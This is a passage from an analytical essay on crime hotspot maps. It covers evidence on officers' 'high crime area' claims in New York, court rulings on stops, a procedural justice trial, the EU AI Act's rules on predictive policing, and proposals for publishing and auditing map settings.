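Courts usually require much less than a map to accept that an area has high crime. Most often, they accept an officer's word, according to *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019). Grunwald and Fagan tested how reliable officers' claims are, using more than two million stops by New York police from 2007 to 2012. After each stop, officers filled in a form with about 20 boxes for their reasons, including one for high crime in the area.

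Officers ticked that box in 57 per cent of stops. In 98 per cent of the city's census block groups, which average about 0.05 square miles, they ticked it in at least 30 per cent of stops. Crime rates explained only 1 per cent of the variation in ticking. This figure alone may understate how well informed officers were, because yes-or-no answers usually leave a lot of variation unexplained. But officers also differed greatly from one another. About a fifth ticked the box in fewer than a quarter of their stops, while two-fifths ticked it in more than three-quarters. Across all stops, the chance of a tick rose more from an area with almost no Black residents to one where everyone was Black than from the safest area in the city to the most dangerous.

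The label didn't help officers identify offenders either. Officers made an arrest in 6.6 per cent of stops on average, and the rate was 1.8 percentage points lower when they ticked the box. Other reasons on the form accounted for more than half of that gap, but a small difference remained. Grunwald and Fagan suspect that officers sometimes use the label to support their weakest stops. They can't prove this from the forms, because officers completed the forms after the stops and the data don't include people whom officers chose not to stop. Fagan had been an expert witness for people who sued the city over its stops.

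These results are a good argument for maps. Replacing an officer's intuition with a map could make police more accountable, because other people can check the map's bandwidth and data window. Grunwald and Fagan suggest that departments designate official high-crime zones, audit stop forms, release data to the public, or use forecasting software to limit officers' discretion. They also want courts to be more precise about the size of area, the period and the types of crime that count. These correspond to a hotspot map's cell size, data window and choice of offences, so courts would in effect be choosing settings.

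A map made to direct patrols is a poor basis for suspecting a particular person. In Shreveport, three-quarters of the highest-risk cells had no property crime in a typical month. Sending an officer to such a cell may be sensible, but a person's presence there is almost no evidence that they are committing a crime. Grunwald and Fagan note that police could design a separate algorithm around the legal standard for suspicion.

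#### Patrolling a hotspot and stopping people there

The Curry case shows how courts can separate the decision to patrol an area from the decision to stop a person there. Richmond police had assigned officers to the Creighton Court housing development because of recent shootings and a murder. One evening the officers heard gunfire, arrived within 35 seconds and stopped several men walking in a field. One of them, Billy Curry, had a gun. The officers had no description of the shooter and no reason to suspect Curry in particular. The judges ruled nine to six that the stop was unlawful, according to the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*.

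The majority refused to give the area's recent shootings special weight, because that would leave its residents with less protection from searches than people elsewhere. Chief Judge Gregory added that police could still use data to decide where to send officers, as long as the officers respected people's rights once there.

Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, argued that hot spots policing had brought help to the scene within seconds. He feared that officers would quietly withdraw from poor neighbourhoods if courts punished them for responding. When Judge Thacker called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large", Wilkinson replied that judges should look at how each city uses it instead of approving or condemning all of it. This standard is reasonable, but judges can apply it only if cities disclose how they make their maps.

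Some state courts also limit how much the label "high crime area" can count toward justifying a stop. Law Commentary's *Stop and Frisk in High Crime Area Does Not Support “Reasonable Suspicion” of Crime* describes a California ruling that a man's presence and movements in such an area did not justify detaining him. The court noted that many law-abiding people live and work in these areas.

Labelling an area as high risk could also harm residents who never meet the police, for example by putting off visitors or employers. The evidence for this kind of stigma is weak. In *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (Verush and Motwani, 2026), some of the 25 people who assessed a hotspot app worried that it would stigmatise neighbourhoods. Their worries don't show how often this happens or how much damage it does.

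### How policing in hotspots affects residents' views

The way officers behave in a hotspot can change what residents think of them. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this in Tucson; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston. The researchers randomly divided 40 high-crime residential streets in each city into two groups, and both groups got hot spots policing for nine months. In one group, the officers had taken a 40-hour course in procedural justice, which means listening to people, being neutral, treating them with respect and showing good motives.

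Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They found that the trained officers listened more and were more respectful. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets fell by 14 per cent relative to the other group, although calls from the public didn't fall significantly.

Researchers also surveyed residents before and after the trial. These are the average changes on a scale from 1 to 4:

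| Residents' view | Trained officers | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Police harass or mistreat people here | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Police use too much force here | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Police treat people fairly (procedural justice) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Police are legitimate, on this street | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Police are legitimate, across the city | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The differences on harassment and force were statistically significant, and the other three were not. The result on force is fragile because it depends on Weisburd and colleagues' use of a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the result on harassment would still be significant, but the p-value for force would double from 0.032 to 0.064, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

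The survey may also have missed some effects. About a third of the sampled households took part, and only 17 per cent did in the second Houston survey, which researchers carried out by telephone because of the pandemic. The trained officers provided only about 50 to 60 per cent of the police time on their streets, so residents also met officers who hadn't taken the course.

The trial is good evidence that police can work in hotspots with fewer arrests and less disrespect. It can't show whether hot spots policing itself damages trust, because every street in the trial received it. It also didn't test whether residents trust the police more when they know the map's settings. The Milwaukee study can't show this either, because every participant could see and change the settings and there was no comparison group.

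If nine months of more respectful policing didn't noticeably change whether residents saw the police as legitimate, publishing a map's bandwidth probably won't on its own. Disclosure could reduce trust if residents learned that their street was a hotspot only under unusual settings. That would still be a reason to publish the settings, because the residents' earlier trust would have rested on a mistake.

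### Present rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union restricts predictions about people much more than predictions about places. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime if they do so solely by profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explains that place-based prediction generally falls outside the ban, and gives the example of a system that scores areas of a city by past crime to help police decide where to patrol.

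The exemption does not cover systems that use an area's risk score as part of a person's profile, because the Commission treats them as person-based. The ban could therefore apply to software that rates a man as a likely offender partly because he lives in a hotspot, but only if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. In such a system, a wider bandwidth could raise the man's score by extending the hotspot to his home.

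Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The ban has applied since February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under the Act's bans. Police must also comply with data protection law and national police law, so using a hotspot map that falls outside the ban can still be illegal.

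The British government promotes hotspot maps through Home Office funding and the planned national AI map. The Home Office discloses some settings for its current map, but the map doesn't show which streets police and councils then choose within each hexagon. Amnesty International UK accuses police forces of "supercharging racism" with predictive systems. Publishing more settings wouldn't answer that charge, because it also concerns biased records and how police treat the people they stop.

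Some US cities have banned predictive policing, including Santa Cruz in 2020 and Oakland in 2021. A ban prevents police from relying on software that residents can't examine. But officers still have to decide where to patrol, and the New York data suggest that their own judgement can be a poor substitute for the software.

The effect of a ban also depends on how the law defines prediction. Colombia's national police have called their weekly heat maps both a predictive model and a recommendation system, while some researchers argue that part of the method only summarises past crime. If a law covers only forecasting software, police could say that an ordinary density map only summarises past crime, and keep using it to plan next week's patrols.

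### Ways to make the settings accountable

#### Publishing the settings and their history

A useful record would let another analyst redraw the map. It would list the offences, the data window, the geocoding method, the software and version, the kernel, the bandwidth, the cell size, the threshold and any manual changes. The software matters because a quartic kernel with a 100-metre bandwidth is defined differently in ArcGIS and spatstat.

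A record of changes to the map's settings would help residents see why their street has become a hotspot. Suppose this year's map has 12 new hotspots, and the force has changed its bandwidth. The analyst can redraw this year's map with last year's bandwidth. If only four of the 12 appear, the other eight depend on the new bandwidth. The same check would show the effect of a software upgrade that changed a default setting.

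Publishing a map's settings takes little more than some of the analyst's time, but a company that sells forecasting software may refuse to reveal how its software works. Publishing the crime records is riskier, because exact locations can identify victims. Publishing the map itself could add to any stigma attached to the areas marked as high risk, and might help offenders predict where police will patrol. A police force could avoid many of these problems by publishing the settings and giving the full records only to an auditor.

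#### Showing how often each area is marked

A police force that decides where to patrol by counting how many reasonable maps mark each area as high risk could also publish those counts. Residents in Milwaukee found it hard to compare maps that replaced one another on the screen, so a single summary would probably be easier to use.

All the maps should mark the same total area, or the result will mostly reflect their different thresholds. The choice of maps to include also matters. In the two-place example town, a quartic kernel ranks Place A first at bandwidths of 100 and 200 metres and Place B first at 300 and 500, so each comes first on half of the maps. If the analyst adds maps at 50 and 150 metres, A comes first on four out of six, although nothing in the town has changed. The percentages are not probabilities, and an analyst could raise or lower them by adding similar maps. The force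 would need to publish the full range of settings and explain why it chose them.

#### Fixing the settings in advance

An analyst who sees several maps before choosing one could pick the map that supports a decision already made or makes last year's patrols look successful. Choosing the settings before drawing the map prevents this, much as the early deadline did in the Portland forecasting contest.

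A police force that fixes its map settings could commit itself to a bad choice. If a new housing estate or a change in how crime is recorded makes the settings unsuitable, the analyst needs to be able to change them. Reviewing the settings on a fixed date and publishing the reason for each change would allow this without letting anyone adjust the map whenever they dislike the result. Fixed settings can still be unfair, because the analyst who chooses them may already know which neighbourhood a wide bandwidth will bring into a hotspot.

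#### Outside audit

An auditor with the original records could redraw the map under other settings, find the areas marked as high risk under only some of them, and check who lives there. An auditor who also had the stop forms could see whether officers stop more people in those areas and how often they find evidence of a crime.

Outsiders have had to rely partly on luck to examine these maps. For example, the analysis of PredPol's forecasts in 38 places used files from an unsecured server. Regular audits would be more dependable, but they need money, skilled staff and access to sensitive records. They might also fail to settle whether the maps work, as happened with an inspector general's review in Los Angeles.

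#### Letting residents help to set the rules

Residents may have more to say about which crimes matter and how police should respond than about the shape of a kernel. Verush and Motwani's prototype for the Swiss city of Bern is one attempt to put such choices in words that people can discuss. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a street can be partly "crowded" and partly "normal" instead of switching from one to the other at a fixed number of people.

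The software combines past crime, recent reports from police and residents, crowds, public events, the time of day and the type of location into a score from 0 to 100, divided into six levels. Under one rule, the risk is very high if past crime and crowd density are both high. Under another, the risk is low if past crime is moderate and few people are around. A resident of a quiet street with regular burglaries could see that rule and object to it. If the score is high but the reports are unverified, the system delays any public alert.

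These rules are easier to understand than a bandwidth, but they don't reduce the number of settings. Someone still has to decide how many people make a crowd, how to combine the rules, and where "high" risk begins. Verush and Motwani say the score bands are provisional and would need local calibration. Some reports from residents may be false, and some groups may report more than others.

The prototype has had very little validation. Verush and Motwani developed it from a university seminar project and introduced the concept to 25 people. Of these, 22 thought it would be useful, and 18 were positive about trust and privacy if there were safeguards such as anonymity and human oversight. About 20 interpreted the risk levels as intended in made-up scenarios. No police force or city has used the system with live crime data, and the study did not test whether it predicts crime, treats neighbourhoods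 fairly or changes trust over time.

Verush and Motwani propose a larger study comparing three versions of the platform: one without predictions, one with ordinary hotspot scores and one with fuzzy-logic explanations. Adding a fourth group, shown the ordinary scores and all the settings used to produce them, would test directly whether disclosing the settings changes people's trust.
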